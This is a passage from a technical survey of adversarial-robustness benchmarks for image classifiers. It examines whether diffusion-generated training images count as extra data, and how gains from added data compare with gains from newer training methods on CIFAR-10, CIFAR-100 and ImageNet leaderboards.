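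The number of images differs greatly too. A million generated images is 20 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used 300 million for its best model, or 6,000 times the size of that set. The amount of computation also rises, and training that model took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

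In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) object to generated images mainly because of the computation involved. Their method, DUCAT, gives each class a dummy twin. The network can put a hard attacked image in the twin class, and a final step can map it back to the original class. In the introduction, they write that methods using extra data or generative models "violate the conventional fairness assumption" of adversarial training, which is that nobody adds data. In the appendix, however, they accept that methods with generated images seem to use the same training set as other methods, and they object to the computation instead.

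Wang, Liu and colleagues estimate that training a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 takes up to 30 hours on an A100 GPU, while adversarial training of a ResNet-18 takes about four hours on an RTX 4090. Supporters of generated data reply that the generator only has to be trained once. Wang, Liu and colleagues answer that this is true only for standard datasets, since anyone with their own dataset would have to train a new generator. They also object to the additional ordinary classifier needed for pseudo-labels, the longer training runs and the larger batches.

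Their comparison looks worst for generated images because the ResNet-18 is so small. On the hardware that Gowal and colleagues used, a WRN-70-16 took about 16 times as long to train as a ResNet-18, so for the big networks at the top of the table, the generator probably takes less compute than the network itself. The labeling classifier takes even less because it needs no adversarial training, and it is unnecessary if the generator takes the class as an input. The compute is worth reporting, but it is a weak reason to call generated images extra data, since larger networks also take more compute and don't count as extra data.

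Wang, Liu and colleagues have a better argument when they say that improvements to the data and improvements to the algorithm are not really competing, since a trainer can combine them. As a demonstration, they trained a WRN-28-10 with DUCAT on a million generated images published by Wang, Pang and colleagues:

| Training of the WRN-28-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
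| DUCAT, no generated images | 90.02% | 58.77% |
| DUCAT, 1 million generated images | 92.60% | 62.74% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 1 million generated images | 91.12% | 63.35% |

The DUCAT run lasted 130 epochs and did not use weight averaging, whereas Wang, Pang and colleagues trained for at least 400 epochs. The two bottom rows therefore differ in much more than the method. The top two rows are a cleaner comparison and suggest a gain of about four points from the extra data. However, AutoAttack badly overestimates the robustness of DUCAT. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduced one DUCAT network's measured robustness from 58.61% to 29.52% with an attack that takes the dummy classes into account.

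### How outside information can get in

The claim that generated images are not external data holds only if the generator learned solely from the benchmark's training set. In practice, outside information can enter in several ways, and some could bring in far more than others.

Choosing a generator by its FID is the most common way for outside data to influence generated images, and probably the least important. FID compares generated and real images using features that the Inception network learned from ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues trained their own BigGAN and kept the version with the best FID, so ImageNet had some influence on their images. But a choice among $k$ candidates can convey at most $\log_2 k$ bits. Bartoldson and colleagues list FIDs for seven generator settings, and a choice among seven conveys less than three bits, compared with 24,576 bits in one uncompressed CIFAR-10 image.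 FID also doesn't reliably predict which images help most. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, StyleGAN2 had a better FID than the diffusion model but gave a lower robust accuracy.

Discriminator guidance is harder to judge. It is one of three generation techniques that Bartoldson and colleagues, who hold first place on CIFAR-10, used to build their training sets. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Refining Generative Process with Discriminator Guidance in Score-based Diffusion Models*, introduced it as a way to improve a diffusion model without retraining it. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step it follows an estimate of the score, the direction in which an image becomes more probable. Kim and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator, to tell real images from generated ones at every noise level. If $d(x,t)$ is the discriminator's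 estimate of the probability that the noisy image $x$ at time $t$ comes from a real one, they add a correction to the score:

$$s(x,t) + \nabla_x \log \frac{d(x,t)}{1-d(x,t)}$$

The fraction estimates how much more likely the image is under the real distribution than under the generator's, so the correction pushes each sample toward images that the generator produces too rarely.

The discriminator adds no outside information if it learns only from CIFAR-10 training images and the generator's own samples, but it may not start from scratch. In the follow-up study *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), CIFAR-10 training adjusts only 2.88 million of the discriminator's 50.6 million parameters. The other 94% presumably come from a network trained earlier. If that network learned from CIFAR-10, they add no outside information either. If it learned from ImageNet, features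 drawn from more than a million outside images influence every step of every sample, which could add far more outside information than choosing by FID.

The same question applies to the leading entry, and the answer is not in RobustBench's notes. Even if the features did come from ImageNet, their effect on the ranking might be small. In Bartoldson and colleagues' list, discriminator guidance has an FID of 1.65, compared with 1.82 for the best setting of the plain diffusion model.

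A pseudo-labeling classifier pre-trained on other images can also bring in outside information through its labels, even if all the generated images come from the benchmark's own data.

Outside data enters most directly through a generator trained on outside images. Gowal and colleagues used one in a single experiment, despite their rule against it for CIFAR-10. For TinyImageNet, a benchmark of 200 ImageNet classes at low resolution, they used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet and kept only samples from those 200 classes. Robust accuracy rose from 21.56% to 26.66%. They report this next to their CIFAR-100 and SVHN results, for which they trained new generators on each benchmark's training set alone. The TinyImageNet gain of 5.1 points may therefore come partly from real ImageNet pictures that the robust classifier was not trained on.

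Text-to-image generators take this much further, because developers train them on huge collections of captioned images from the web. A researcher could use one to make a million pictures of cats and trucks, add them to CIFAR-10 and truthfully report that every added image was generated. In terms of information, this would be much closer to using 80M-TI than to flipping the training images. The web collection might also include the originals of some test images.

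### From augmentation to web-trained generators

These sources of training images form a scale, from those that depend only on the benchmark's training set to those that consist of outside images:

| Source of added images | Outside images involved | Extra data? |
|---|---|---|
| Crops, flips and blends of training images | none | no, on either side |
| Generator trained only on the benchmark's training set | none | disputed |
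| The same, with an outside network choosing or guiding the samples | indirectly, through the network's features | unsettled |
| Generator trained on a larger dataset, such as ImageNet for TinyImageNet | over a million | yes, by Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 rule |
| Text-to-image generator trained on web images | a large part of the web | yes, by the same rule |
| Real outside images, such as those from 80M-TI | the added images themselves | yes, on both sides |

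Gowal and colleagues count data as extra only from the third row down, as do Wang, Pang and colleagues. In their introduction, Wang, Liu and colleagues start at the second row, so anything from a generative model breaks the assumption of equal data. Under the test by Li and colleagues, the second row does not count as extra data, but the standard for the third is stricter than Gowal and colleagues' because even a few bits from an outside network would count.

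RobustBench's convention counts the second row as using no extra data. The convention is much less clear about the three rows below, where only the generator, or a network that helps it, was trained on outside images.

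## Experiments that train the same methods with and without extra data

Researchers can measure how much added images change a score by training the same methods with and without them. In the main study of this kind, published in 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 outside images raised the score by six to eight points with each of three losses. Replacing the standard loss with either of two newer ones raised it by about one point, and one of the two lost this advantage when the outside images were added.

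### How the 2020 study worked

The baseline is a WRN-28-10 trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training (AT). In one setting, it learns from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images alone. In the other, half of every batch comes from Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 images from 80M-TI. Gowal and colleagues then changed one factor at a time, usually in both settings. For each variant, they trained two networks and kept the one that did better on 1,024 validation images. They tested it with two of AutoAttack's four attacks plus MultiTargeted. On two published networks, this combination gave results within 0.06 points of the full AutoAttack. They also trained the baseline ten times in each setting, and the spread was about a quarter of a point in both.

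The baseline trains for 200 epochs in batches of 128 without outside images, and for 400 epochs in batches of 1,024 with them. Each budget suits its training set, but the difference means that the 7.6-point gap between the baselines is not purely a gain from extra data. In other runs from the study, the gap is between 5.9 and 7.8 points when both settings use the same batch size, depending on the size. It is 6.6 points when both train for 200 epochs and 8.3 when both train for 400. A range of six to eight points therefore summarizes the gap more fairly than 7.6.

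### The two-by-two calculation

The results below are for AT, TRADES and MART. MART is a 2020 loss that treats misclassified training images differently from correctly classified ones.

| | CIFAR-10 only | With 80M-TI images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.61 (data gain) |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 59.45% | 7.54 (data gain) |
| MART | 51.93% | 58.25% | 6.32 (data gain) |
| Method gain of TRADES over AT | +1.11 | +1.04 | −0.07 (interaction) |
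| Method gain of MART over AT | +1.13 | −0.16 | −1.29 (interaction) |

The method and data gains are easy to separate for TRADES. Going from AT without outside images to TRADES with them raises robust accuracy by 8.65 points. If the method changes first, it contributes 1.11 points and the images contribute 7.54. If the images are added first, the method contributes 1.04 points and the images 7.61. TRADES accounts for about an eighth of the total in either order.

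With MART, the total improvement is 7.45 points, and MART's share depends on which change comes first. If the loss changes first, MART accounts for 1.13 points, or 15% of the total. If the images are added first, they account for 7.61 points and MART for −0.16. Both calculations use the same four numbers and neither is more correct, so there is no single figure for MART's share of the improvement.

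It is more useful to report both method gains than to combine them into one number. MART adds about a point when training uses only the CIFAR-10 images, and nothing when it also uses the 500,000 outside images. Averaging the two orders would credit MART with 0.49 points, an improvement nobody would see in practice.

These differences are small enough that chance matters. If TRADES and MART vary between runs as much as AT does, an interaction has a standard error of roughly 0.37 points, because the AT figures are averages of ten runs and each of the others comes from a single network. MART's −1.29 is more than three times that and is probably real. The true value for TRADES, measured at −0.07, could easily be zero, and MART's −0.16 with outside images isn't evidence enough that MART is harmful. Picking the better of two networks also favors the newer losses slightly, since their scores are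 compared with an average, but the advantage should be less than 0.15 points.

### Other changes tested in both settings

Gowal and colleagues tested many other parts of the training recipe with and without the outside images. The table gives the change in robust accuracy relative to the AT baseline in the same setting.

| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With 80M-TI images | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
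| Stepwise learning-rate schedule instead of cosine | +3.31 | +0.54 | −2.77 |
| TRADES, with attacks that maximize cross-entropy | +1.96 | +0.57 | −1.39 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 | −0.68 |
| AT with a 20% larger attack limit in training | +1.01 | +0.36 | −0.65 |
| 16 attack steps in training instead of 10 | +0.51 | +0.46 | −0.05 |
| Swish activation instead of ReLU | +0.80 | +1.13 | +0.33 |
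| WRN-34-20 instead of WRN-28-10 | +2.11 | +2.49 | +0.38 |
| GELU activation instead of ReLU | −0.14 | +0.96 | +1.10 |

The second row compares two ways of attacking training images in TRADES. The usual version maximizes the penalty term, while the variant maximizes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, as AT does, and keeps the rest of TRADES. The variant scores 0.85 points higher without images from outside CIFAR-10 (52.76% against 51.91%) but 0.47 points lower with them. Papers that tested the variant in only one of these settings could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it improves on TRADES, without misreporting their results.

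The ranking of activation functions also changes when outside images are added. Without them, the order from best to worst is Swish, leaky ReLU, ReLU, GELU, softplus and ELU. With them, GELU moves from fourth place to second, only 0.17 points behind Swish. Some of this is probably noise, since Swish and GELU are very similar functions and it would be odd if only one of them really helped on CIFAR-10. Swish's gain without outside images is also a little uncertain, since the published text gives 0.80 points but the detailed scores imply 0.60.

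The gains that shrink most with extra data tend to come from changes that help a network learn more from few images, while a larger network or a better activation function helps at least as much when there are more images. This pattern is plausible, but it is a post hoc reading of the results table, and several of the interactions are within one or two standard errors of zero.

Tuning is a more practical problem, as weight averaging shows. The decay rate sets how far back the average reaches. The +1.41 in the table comes from a decay of 0.999 and the +0.73 from a decay of 0.995. With outside images, a decay of 0.999 lowers robust accuracy by 1.25 points. Someone who tuned the decay on CIFAR-10 alone and kept the same value after adding the images would conclude that weight averaging hurts when there is plenty of data.

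The decay applies per training step, and a step covers eight times as many images in the setting with outside data. Counted in images, the two decays behind the published gains average over similar stretches of training, so comparing them is reasonable. But this is easy to miss, and the same mistake is possible with any setting that interacts with batch size or training length. TRADES has a similar problem with the attack limit used in training. Raising the limit by 10% adds 0.89 points without outside images but subtracts 0.24 with them.

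Small method gains can still add up. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi and colleagues retrained the WRN-28-10 with TRADES, weight averaging and Swish together. It reached 54.44% without outside images and 63.05% with them, 3.64 and 4.64 points above the respective AT baselines. The combined recipe gained more with outside images than without, even though two of its three main ingredients individually gained less. However, the version with outside images also trained for longer and used a better mix of real and added images, which could account for the difference.

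Nearly all of these single-factor results come from CIFAR-10 with one attack limit. Gowal and colleagues also trained their finished recipe on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10 under the Euclidean threat model, where extra data added 7.0 and 6.0 points. They didn't test each ingredient separately in those settings, so the data gain has been checked more widely than the method gains.

### Choosing and mixing the outside images

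"With extra data" is a less fixed condition than the two columns make it look, because results also depend on which images are selected. Gowal and colleagues repeated Carmon and colleagues' selection procedure on 80M-TI with a different classifier and again took the 500,000 highest-scoring images. AT reached 59.12% with the new selection, 0.71 points more than with the old one. The source, the number of images and the robust training method were the same. On the much larger WRN-70-16, with the finished recipe, the new selection added 0.81 points.

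More images did not always help. With the new classifier's selections, 200,000 images gave 57.29%, 500,000 gave 59.12% and a million gave 58.89%. The drop after 500,000 is within the noise, but the extra images brought no clear benefit. A bigger selection includes more images that the classifier is less sure about, and probably more that belong to none of the ten classes.

The ratio of CIFAR-10 to outside images also affects robust accuracy. The baseline draws half of each batch from each source. Changing this to 30% CIFAR-10 and 70% outside images added 0.95 points. With 90% CIFAR-10 images, most of the gain from the extra data disappeared, and robust accuracy was only 51.79%.

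Reselecting the images or changing the mix therefore helps about as much as replacing AT with TRADES. If a new method uses its own selection of outside images, the selection alone could produce a one-point advantage over an older method. A fair comparison needs the same image files, the same pseudo-labels and a mix tuned for both methods.

### Early stopping and the newer losses

Overfitting during adversarial training helps explain why extra images can make a method redundant. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust test accuracy throughout training. On CIFAR-10 it peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, and fell to 48.6% by the end. This 8.2-point drop is larger than the gain from most published improvements to adversarial training. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet.

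The published TRADES result of about 56.6% came from a checkpoint near the peak of robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. With the same network and 20-step PGD attack as the TRADES paper, their best adversarial training (AT) checkpoint reached 57.7%. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from newer algorithms.

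They chose these checkpoints by test accuracy, which is not a fair way to pick a model, but this hardly affects the conclusion. On a smaller ResNet-18, using 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop gave 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint on the test set.

Rice and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting on the ResNet-18. At the best checkpoints, robust accuracy was 53.6% with weight decay, 53.7% with mixup (blending pairs of images), and 53.3% with cutout (blanking out a patch of each image). None of these was meaningfully better than early stopping alone. Only adding Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 outside images gave a clear improvement, to 59.8%. This still required early stopping, because robust accuracy varied widely between epochs and averaged only 52.9% over the last five.

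Gowal and colleagues disputed the conclusion about newer losses. All of their networks used early stopping, and TRADES still beat AT by about a point both with and without outside images. The two studies used different attacks, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The advantage of TRADES appears only under the stronger attacks. Under a plain 40-step PGD attack, Gowal and colleagues reported 53.87% for AT and 53.85% for TRADES without outside images, a tie much like the one Rice and colleagues had found. With outside images, AT was slightly ahead, at 61.46% to 61.11%.

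Evaluating with a weak attack can also produce a false method gain. Without extra data, adversarial training with a margin-based attack scored 0.85 points higher than the baseline under plain PGD but 2.01 points lower under stronger attacks.

### CutMix and the limits of extra regularization

The CutMix augmentation pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels accordingly. Early attempts to use such augmentations in adversarial training went badly. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, RandAugment, which applies random combinations of image transformations, lowered scores by 3.4 points without outside images and by 5.9 with them.

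Rebuffi and colleagues made augmentation improve robustness by combining it with weight averaging. They reasoned that weight averaging, which resembles an ensemble of checkpoints from different times in training, should help most when those checkpoints are all good. With the standard augmentation (padding, random cropping and flipping), robust overfitting makes the later checkpoints worse. CutMix prevents this decline but doesn't raise peak robustness, so by itself it appears to offer no advantage over early stopping. But it leaves a long run of good checkpoints to average, and the averaged model is better than any of them.

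They tested this with no added images, with Carmon and colleagues' outside images, and with a million images from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Added images | Standard augmentation | CutMix | Method gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | none | 54.44% | 57.50% | +3.06 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million generated | 60.73% | 60.73% | 0.00 |
| WRN-28-10 | 500,000 from 80M-TI | 63.05% | 62.06% | −0.99 |
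| WRN-70-16 | none | 57.17% | 60.07% | +2.90 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated | 63.58% | 64.20% | +0.62 |
| WRN-70-16 | 500,000 from 80M-TI | 65.88% | 66.56% | +0.68 |

The three-point gain from CutMix without added images is well established, since ten runs with each augmentation had a spread of less than half a point. On the smaller network, the gain vanishes with generated images and becomes a loss with outside ones. The gain from data depends just as much on the augmentation. Adding the 500,000 outside images improves the WRN-28-10 by 8.61 points with the standard augmentation and by 4.56 with CutMix. The benefits of CutMix and the outside images partly overlap, so each helps less when the other is already in use.

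CutMix helps mostly by limiting robust overfitting. A network that trains for 400 epochs on 50,000 images trains on each one hundreds of times, and it can learn to resist attacks on those images in ways that don't carry over to new ones. CutMix makes this harder because the network never trains on quite the same picture twice. Adding half a million new images makes it harder more directly, and in Rebuffi and colleagues' training curves it completely removes the late fall in robust accuracy. CutMix then has no fall to prevent, but the network still has to use capacity on patched-together pictures. This would explain why CutMix hurts the WRN-28-10 and still helps the much larger WRN-70-16.

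Weight averaging itself fits the account less well. If it works best when there is no overfitting, it should help more with outside images, but in the 2020 study it helped about half as much with them as without. One possible reason is that it both combines good checkpoints, which extra data should make easier, and makes the result less sensitive to exactly when training stops, which matters most when robust accuracy is about to fall.

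CutMix does not always become redundant when generated images are added. On CIFAR-100, it improved a WRN-28-10 by 1.75 points without generated images and by 1.62 with them, almost the same gain. On the larger network, the gain fell from 2.62 to 1.35. CutMix may still help because CIFAR-100 has so few real images per class that the networks overfit even with a million generated images. On SVHN, CutMix added only 0.49 points without generated images and 0.19 with them, and these gains are too small to show whether it became redundant.

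Wang and colleagues repeated the augmentation test on CIFAR-10 in 2023 with a million images from a better diffusion model. The standard augmentation gave 63.35%, and none of the five alternatives beat it. CutMix gave 62.81%. IDBH, which was designed for adversarial training and was the best of the group without added images, gave 63.24%. Early stopping added almost ten points in their runs without generated images but made practically no difference with 20 million of them.

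### Newer methods with generated images

If extra data can replace regularization, strong regularization should also reduce the benefit of extra data. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) provides some evidence for this. Its method, ADR, replaces each hard label with a blend of the correct class and the predictions of the weight-averaged network, so a cat image may be labeled as partly dog. Combined with weight averaging and another technique against overfitting, ADR reached 28.50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. Adding a million generated images raised this by only 1.09 points, and the gain with a WRN-34-10 was 0.59 points.

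The same kind of images added 2.48 points to Rebuffi and colleagues' WRN-28-10 with the standard augmentation, but the networks and training recipes are different. Wu and colleagues didn't train their own baseline with generated images, so they have only three of the four combinations of method and data. Without the fourth, we can't calculate the baseline's gain from the images or the interaction between method and data. They note that their 28.50% without generated images equals an earlier result for a similar network with a million of them. That is a good result for the method, but it doesn't show that the method and the images are interchangeable.

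A more complete test came in 2026. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, proposed using a diffusion model for more than making images. While the classifier trains on attacked images, an additional loss term pushes its internal features toward those that a frozen diffusion model computes for the same images. They tested this on ImageNet, at an attack limit of 4/255, with and without 4 million generated images, and ran every cell three times:

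| Network | Generated images | Without feature alignment | With feature alignment | Method gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | none | 49.40% | 51.77% | +2.37 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% | +2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 51.62% | 52.95% | +1.33 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 54.88% | 55.53% | +0.65 |

On the ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, the generated images add 4.94 points without alignment and 4.65 with it. The interaction of −0.29 is about as large as its standard error, so the data and method gains are roughly additive. On the ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the images add 3.26 points without alignment and 2.58 with it, and the method gain halves when the images are added. The interaction of −0.68 is about four standard errors from zero, although three runs per cell are few for estimating the spread.

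This is probably the cleanest two-by-two comparison with generated images, but its "none" rows still depend on outside data. Both networks start from DINOv3, which was pre-trained on a very large collection of web images. The aligned networks in those rows also learn from a diffusion model, though they never train on its images. The table therefore measures what generated images add to networks that already have a lot of outside information, which may be one reason the data gains are smaller than on CIFAR-10.

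On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues found that the method gain from alignment drops from 2.44 points without generated images to 0.74 with 1 million and 0.55 with 20 million. In their comparison, the gain from IKL, a modified version of the penalty in TRADES, drops from 1.88 points to 0.44 with 20 million images. These figures are harder to interpret because the network also changes, from a WRN-34-10 without generated images to a WRN-28-10 with them, and because the baselines come from earlier papers or released weights instead of new runs. Still, both gains fall by more than two thirds, and such a modest change of network is unlikely to explain all of that.

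Training time also affects this comparison. With a million generated images, alignment raised the WRN-28-10 from 63.35% to 64.09% in 400 epochs. Without alignment, the same network reached 63.96% in 800 epochs. Alignment adds only about 4% to the training time, so it produces a similar gain with much less training time than doubling the epochs. A table that listed only the 64.09% and the 63.96% would leave out this difference and make the method look almost worthless.

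## Comparing leaderboard entries that differ in one factor

Controlled experiments cover only a few methods. The leaderboard covers dozens, but its scores are observational data. Nobody assigned extra images to methods at random, and the newest methods tend to come with the newest and largest image sets. Medical researchers who can't run a trial often compare treated and untreated patients of similar age and health, and leaderboard entries can be matched in a similar way. If two entries use the same network and the same added images, the difference between their scores mostly reflects the method. If they use the same network and training recipe, it mostly reflects the data.

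The entries have to match in the number of generated images as well as in the extra-data mark. On the CIFAR-10 table of RobustBench, eight WRN-28-10 entries have a cross under "Extra data" and a note about generated images. Their scores span seven points, from 60.73% to 67.73%, but the three that used 1 million images are within 0.31 points of each other, and the two that used 20 million are 0.42 points apart. A reader who matched only the network and the mark would credit the methods with several points that probably came from the images and longer training.

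### The WRN-70-16 with five training sets

The longest series of entries that share a network is the WRN-70-16 series on CIFAR-10. It excludes the leader, at 73.71%, which uses a larger network.

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy | Gain over the first row | Other changes from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.14% | – | – |
| 1 million generated | 64.20% | +7.06 | CutMix, larger batches, longer training |
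| Outside images from 80M-TI | 65.87% | +8.73 | few; same study and nearly the same recipe |
| 100 million generated | 66.10% | +8.96 | larger batches, ten times as many epochs |
| 50 million from a newer generator | 70.69% | +13.55 | larger batches, ten times as many epochs, softened labels |

The gain of 8.73 points from outside images is the easiest to interpret because both scores come from the 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues. Rebuffi and colleagues retrained both versions for more epochs in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* and got almost the same scores, 57.17% and 65.88%. Their run with outside images was longer than the one without, but the shorter run probably wouldn't have benefited from more training. When Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 without added images for 800 epochs instead of 400, its robust accuracy fell from 54.57% to 53.13%, even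 with early stopping.

Only part of the 7.06 points in the second row comes from the images. In Rebuffi and colleagues' CutMix experiments, the same images added 6.41 points with the standard augmentation, bringing the score to 63.58%, and 4.13 points with CutMix.

Going from 1 million to 100 million generated images, the score probably rises by 2.52 points, starting from the 63.58% entry. Starting from the 64.20% entry would give 1.90 points, but that entry's identifier includes "cutmix" and the 100-million entry's does not. Gowal and colleagues also trained the later network for longer, at 2,000 epochs. It is unclear how much longer, because they and Rebuffi and colleagues, two overlapping groups, report the same 63.58%, but one paper describes 400 epochs of training and the other 800. In either case, this step combines more images with more training.

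The last step is more informative. Wang and colleagues scored 4.59 points higher than the previous entry with half as many images and the same network, batch size and number of epochs. Their main change was to replace the image generator DDPM, a diffusion model from 2020, with EDM, a 2022 model whose images are closer to real ones by FID.

They also changed the labels. Their generator takes the class as an input, so the images need no pseudo-labels. On a WRN-28-10, these images gave 0.90 points more than images from a version of the generator without class inputs. Label smoothing, which shifts a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, added 0.52 points. If both effects carried over to the larger network and added up, the better images would account for the remaining gain of about 3.2 points.

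Another pair of studies allows a check with fewer images and less training. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) used a million DDPM images in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, and Wang and colleagues used a million EDM images. Both trained for 400 epochs with a batch size of 512.

| Benchmark and network | DDPM images | EDM images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
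| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 61.51% | 63.35% | +1.84 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 63.74% | 65.54% | +1.80 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 31.40% | 35.65% | +4.25 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 33.65% | 38.69% | +5.04 |

The DDPM runs had the newer loss, so the difference in loss functions probably doesn't explain EDM's advantage. The larger gain on CIFAR-100 fits the larger improvement in image quality there, with FID falling from 5.58 to 2.09, compared with 3.28 to 1.82 on CIFAR-10.

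Another pair of leaderboard entries, from Rebuffi and colleagues, compares real and generated images. Both are WRN-70-16 models trained with CutMix, using the same batch size and number of epochs. The model trained with 500,000 extra images from 80M-TI scored 2.36 points higher than the one trained with a million DDPM images.

### Methods trained on the same number of generated images

Comparing methods requires keeping the data fixed. The three WRN-28-10 entries with a million generated images score 60.73%, 60.97% and 61.04%. The 60.73% entry is the TRADES and CutMix recipe of Rebuffi and colleagues.

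The second is HAT, from *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli. HAT adds deliberately mislabeled examples to stop adversarial training from pushing the decision boundary unnecessarily far from the training images. The third is SCORE, by Pang and colleagues, which measures the difference between two predictions with squared error instead of the usual KL divergence.

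Two further methods have entries with more images. The decoupled KL loss, which Huang and colleagues call IKL in their comparison, splits the KL penalty in TRADES into a squared-error part and a cross-entropy part and modifies both. *Robust Principles* (2023), by Peng and colleagues, changes the architecture rather than the training method. It adjusts the balance of depth and width, the first layers and the design of the blocks, but the goal is still to improve robustness without more data.

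The table pairs each of these entries with one that uses a standard network of the same size and the same number of generated images.

| Benchmark and network | Generated images | Earlier recipe | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1 million | 56.66% | HAT, 57.09% | +0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 60.73% | HAT, 60.97% | +0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 60.73% | SCORE, 61.04% | +0.31 |
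| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 64.20% | SCORE, 63.35% | −0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | Decoupled KL, 67.73% | +0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | Peng and colleagues' architecture, 71.07% | +0.38 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1 million | 28.50% | HAT, 28.88% | +0.38 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 32.06% | SCORE, 31.08% | −0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 34.64% | SCORE, 33.05% | −1.59 |
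| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 38.77% | Decoupled KL, 39.18% | +0.41 |

All of the improvements are smaller than half a point. In the WRN-70-16 series, by contrast, every switch from CIFAR-10 alone to a different training set came with a gain of at least seven points.

The rows for SCORE and HAT are weaker evidence than they appear, because a ranking by robust accuracy does not reflect gains in clean accuracy. Both methods are mainly meant to raise clean accuracy without losing robustness, and both did so. On the WRN-28-10, clean accuracy was 87.33% for the earlier recipe, 88.16% for HAT and 88.61% for SCORE.

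SCORE also had less training. Pang and colleagues used 400 epochs and batches of 512 because of limited computing resources, compared with the 800 epochs and batches of 1,024 they list for the earlier recipe. When Wang and colleagues doubled both the epochs and the batch size with a million EDM images, robust accuracy rose by 0.61 points. With equal training, SCORE might therefore have led by nearly a point on the WRN-28-10. SCORE scored lower in three comparisons, all against networks trained with CutMix, which SCORE did not use. The best SCORE runs beat the same networks trained without CutMix by 0.16 to 0.59 points.

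The choice of settings matters about as much as the choice of method here. The SCORE entry uses a penalty weight of $\beta=3$. With $\beta=4$, the same method scored 61.51%, which is 0.47 points higher and more than the gap between the three methods. Part of that increase was luck, since repeated runs at $\beta=4$ averaged 61.11%.

SCORE's small gain isn't necessarily a result of the added images, either. On a ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-10, with five runs per setting, squared error improved TRADES by just 0.30 points and ordinary adversarial training by 1.02 points.

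*Robust Principles* reports a larger gain in its own comparison, from 65.02% to 66.33% on a WRN-70-16. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with the same network, more than five points above that baseline, so the baseline must have had less data, less training or both. The architecture gained 1.31 points over this weaker baseline and 0.38 over the stronger one from Wang and colleagues. More or better data may have reduced the architecture's benefit, but the two comparisons probably differ in other ways too.

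### Sampling error and paired tests

Gaps of 0.4 points are close to the limit of what 10,000 test images can show. If a network's true robust accuracy is $p$ and the test set has $n$ images, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0047$$

or 0.47 points for a score of 67%. For the difference between two such scores on separate test sets, the standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 0.66 points. On that basis, the 0.42-point lead of the decoupled KL loss is well within the noise. The 8.73-point gain from outside images is more than twelve standard errors.

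This calculation is too pessimistic for small gaps, because RobustBench tests every network on the same images. Many of the images are easy enough for both networks to resist the attack or hard enough for both to fail. These images add to the uncertainty of each score but cancel out in the difference. Only the images on which the networks disagree matter. If $b$ images defeat only the second network and $c$ defeat only the first, then

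$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

The decoupled KL loss leads by 42 images. If the two networks disagree on 400 images, the standard error is 0.20 points and the lead is about twice that. If they disagree on 1,000, the standard error is 0.32 points and the lead could easily be due to chance. The lead is significant at the usual 5% level if the networks disagree on fewer than about 460 images.

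The leaderboard doesn't show the number of disagreements. But the package by Croce and colleagues includes both networks, so anyone could run AutoAttack on them and count the disagreements.

A paired test accounts for chance in which images are in the test set, but not for chance in training. Wang and colleagues trained one WRN-28-10 set-up five times with a million generated images and got 63.35% with a spread of ±0.12. If that spread also applies to the entries with 20 million images, the difference between two single runs would typically vary by about 0.17 points, so a lead of 0.42 points is probably not just due to chance in training. In the runs by Rebuffi and colleagues without added images, the spread was about three times as large, at ±0.39.

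### Larger differences without generated images

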